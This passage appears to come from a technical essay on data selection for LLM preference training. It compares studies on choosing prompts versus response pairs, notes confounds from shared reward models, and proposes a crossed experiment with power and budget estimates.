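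The papers report different starting scores for the same model. Before preference training, Tulu 3 8B scored 18.1 on AlpacaEval 2 in Xiao, Kim and colleagues' study of hard prompts, 12.7 in Pan and colleagues' study and 8.3 in Melikidze and colleagues'. Differences in evaluation settings presumably explain much of this, and they could also change the size of a gain. Equal gains also aren't equivalent at different starting scores, because rising from 8% to 18% multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5, while rising from 48% to 58% multiplies them by 1.5.

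The baselines also differ. RIP's 9.4-point gain is relative to training on every prompt, PVar's gains are relative to training on a random half, and Pan and colleagues' 10.7-point gain is relative to training with deliberately poor chosen responses. Few developers would pick poor responses on purpose, so the last figure overstates what a developer could gain in practice.

Even with identical settings, the value of one choice can depend on the other. Suppose a single experiment gave these win rates:

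| | Random responses | Response rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 30 | 40 |
| Prompt rule | 34 | 41 |

A paper that paired responses at random would report a 4-point gain from the prompt rule, while one that already used the response rule would report a 1-point gain. Both results would be correct, but only the second is relevant to a developer who plans to use the response rule.

### Studies that come close

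A crossed experiment tests all four combinations of random or selected prompts with random or selected responses. Muldrew and colleagues come close to this design, with runs that used random choice, prompt entropy, implicit reward difference, and both rules together. Using both rules gained an average of 3.0 points over random choice, barely more than the 2.6 points from implicit reward difference alone. But each prompt had only one pair of responses, so the experiment can't measure the effect of response choice.

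*CoAct* ran the same four arms on Llama 3 8B, but with the pair rule reversed. After four rounds on GSM8K, accuracy had risen from 23.5% to 34.6% with random choice, 36.6% with entropy, 37.3% with the pair rule and 39.4% with both. The gain over random choice from using both was almost exactly the sum of the gains from using each alone. On a harder set of maths problems, however, random choice was level with all three alternatives after the first round.

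Mehta and colleagues ran a synthetic test with known reward functions, covering three of the four combinations of active or random prompt choice with active or random response choice. Choosing both prompts and responses actively worked better than choosing only the responses actively, so prompt choice helped. They did not test active prompts with random responses, and each prompt and response was a single number rather than text.

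Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate many responses per prompt and spread a label budget over all possible response pairs. They choose how often to sample each pair with the aim of improving the final DPO policy, and report better results per label than common alternatives. Their method optimises across all prompts together, so some prompts can get many labels and others few. Rerunning it with the same number of labels for every prompt would show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of pairs alone.

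As described earlier, Yu and colleagues tested RIP's gap filter with a different rejected response. Their result also suggests that prompt choice and response choice don't simply duplicate each other, but one reward model scored everything in that test.

### One reward model in several roles

The same problem affects much of the evidence for prompt selection. In the main experiments on PVar, RIP, eva and easy prompts, one reward model both ranked the prompts and labeled the responses as chosen or rejected. Guo and colleagues tested PVar once with labels from a separate judge, GPT-4, but did not compare it with a random set of prompts of the same size.

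When developers use the same reward scores to choose both prompts and responses, their rule for choosing prompts also partly determines which response pairs they get. If each training pair consists of the best and worst responses to a prompt, keeping the prompts with the largest reward gaps between those responses also keeps the pairs with the largest gaps. Keeping the prompts with the highest mean reward usually raises the reward of the chosen response too. An apparent gain from better prompts could therefore come from better pairs, which the developer might have obtained by sampling more responses to ordinary prompts.

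Using the same reward model to choose prompts and label responses carries its errors into both steps. Suppose five responses to a prompt are equally good, but their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average 2.3 points, so the prompt will look worth labelling. If the same model then compares those two responses, its label will always favour the higher-scoring one, even though it is no better. An independent judge would pick each response half the time, which would show the developer that the label was worth little.

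Melikidze and colleagues separate these roles better. One model predicts the rewards used to pick responses, and a separate language model judges the pair. But the predictor learns from the judge's labels, so it may pick up the judge's biases.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A developer could settle the matter for a particular pair of rules by crossing them:

| | Random pair for each prompt | Pair picked by the response rule |
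|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Prompts picked by the prompt rule | Run 3 | Run 4 |

Every selected prompt should get exactly one labelled pair in all four runs, so that the response rule can't also affect which prompts are labelled. The prompt rule and the response rule should use different reward models, and people should supply the labels. All runs should start from the same policy and train for the same number of steps.

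The experiment should report comparisons at equal numbers of labels and at equal total budgets. Giving every run 1,000 labels tests which labels are most useful. But at the invented prices used earlier, choosing prompts by their sampled responses costs $96 more than choosing them at random. An equal budget is therefore fairer to random choice, because Run 1 could spend the $96 it saves on 96 more labels.

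The average effect of the prompt rule is half of [(Run 3 − Run 1) + (Run 4 − Run 2)], and the average effect of the response rule is half of [(Run 2 − Run 1) + (Run 4 − Run 3)]. The difference between them is Run 3 − Run 2, so comparing Runs 2 and 3 is enough to tell which rule matters more. Runs 1 and 4 are still needed to find out whether either rule beats random choice and whether using both is worthwhile.

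Each cell needs several training runs. If repeated runs vary by 1.3 points, as they did in Xiao, Kim and colleagues' Tulu runs, detecting a one-point average effect at two standard errors takes about 7 runs per cell. Detecting a one-point difference between the two rules takes about 14 runs per cell, and detecting a one-point change in one rule's effect when the other is also used takes about 27. Each repeated run should use new random prompts and responses as well as a new training seed, since a lucky sample could otherwise favour one cell in every run.

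People should also compare the finished policies on prompts that neither rule helped choose. About 1,100 comparisons are enough to tell a 53% win rate from an even split at two standard errors. At $1 each, they would cost about as much as the labels for one training run.
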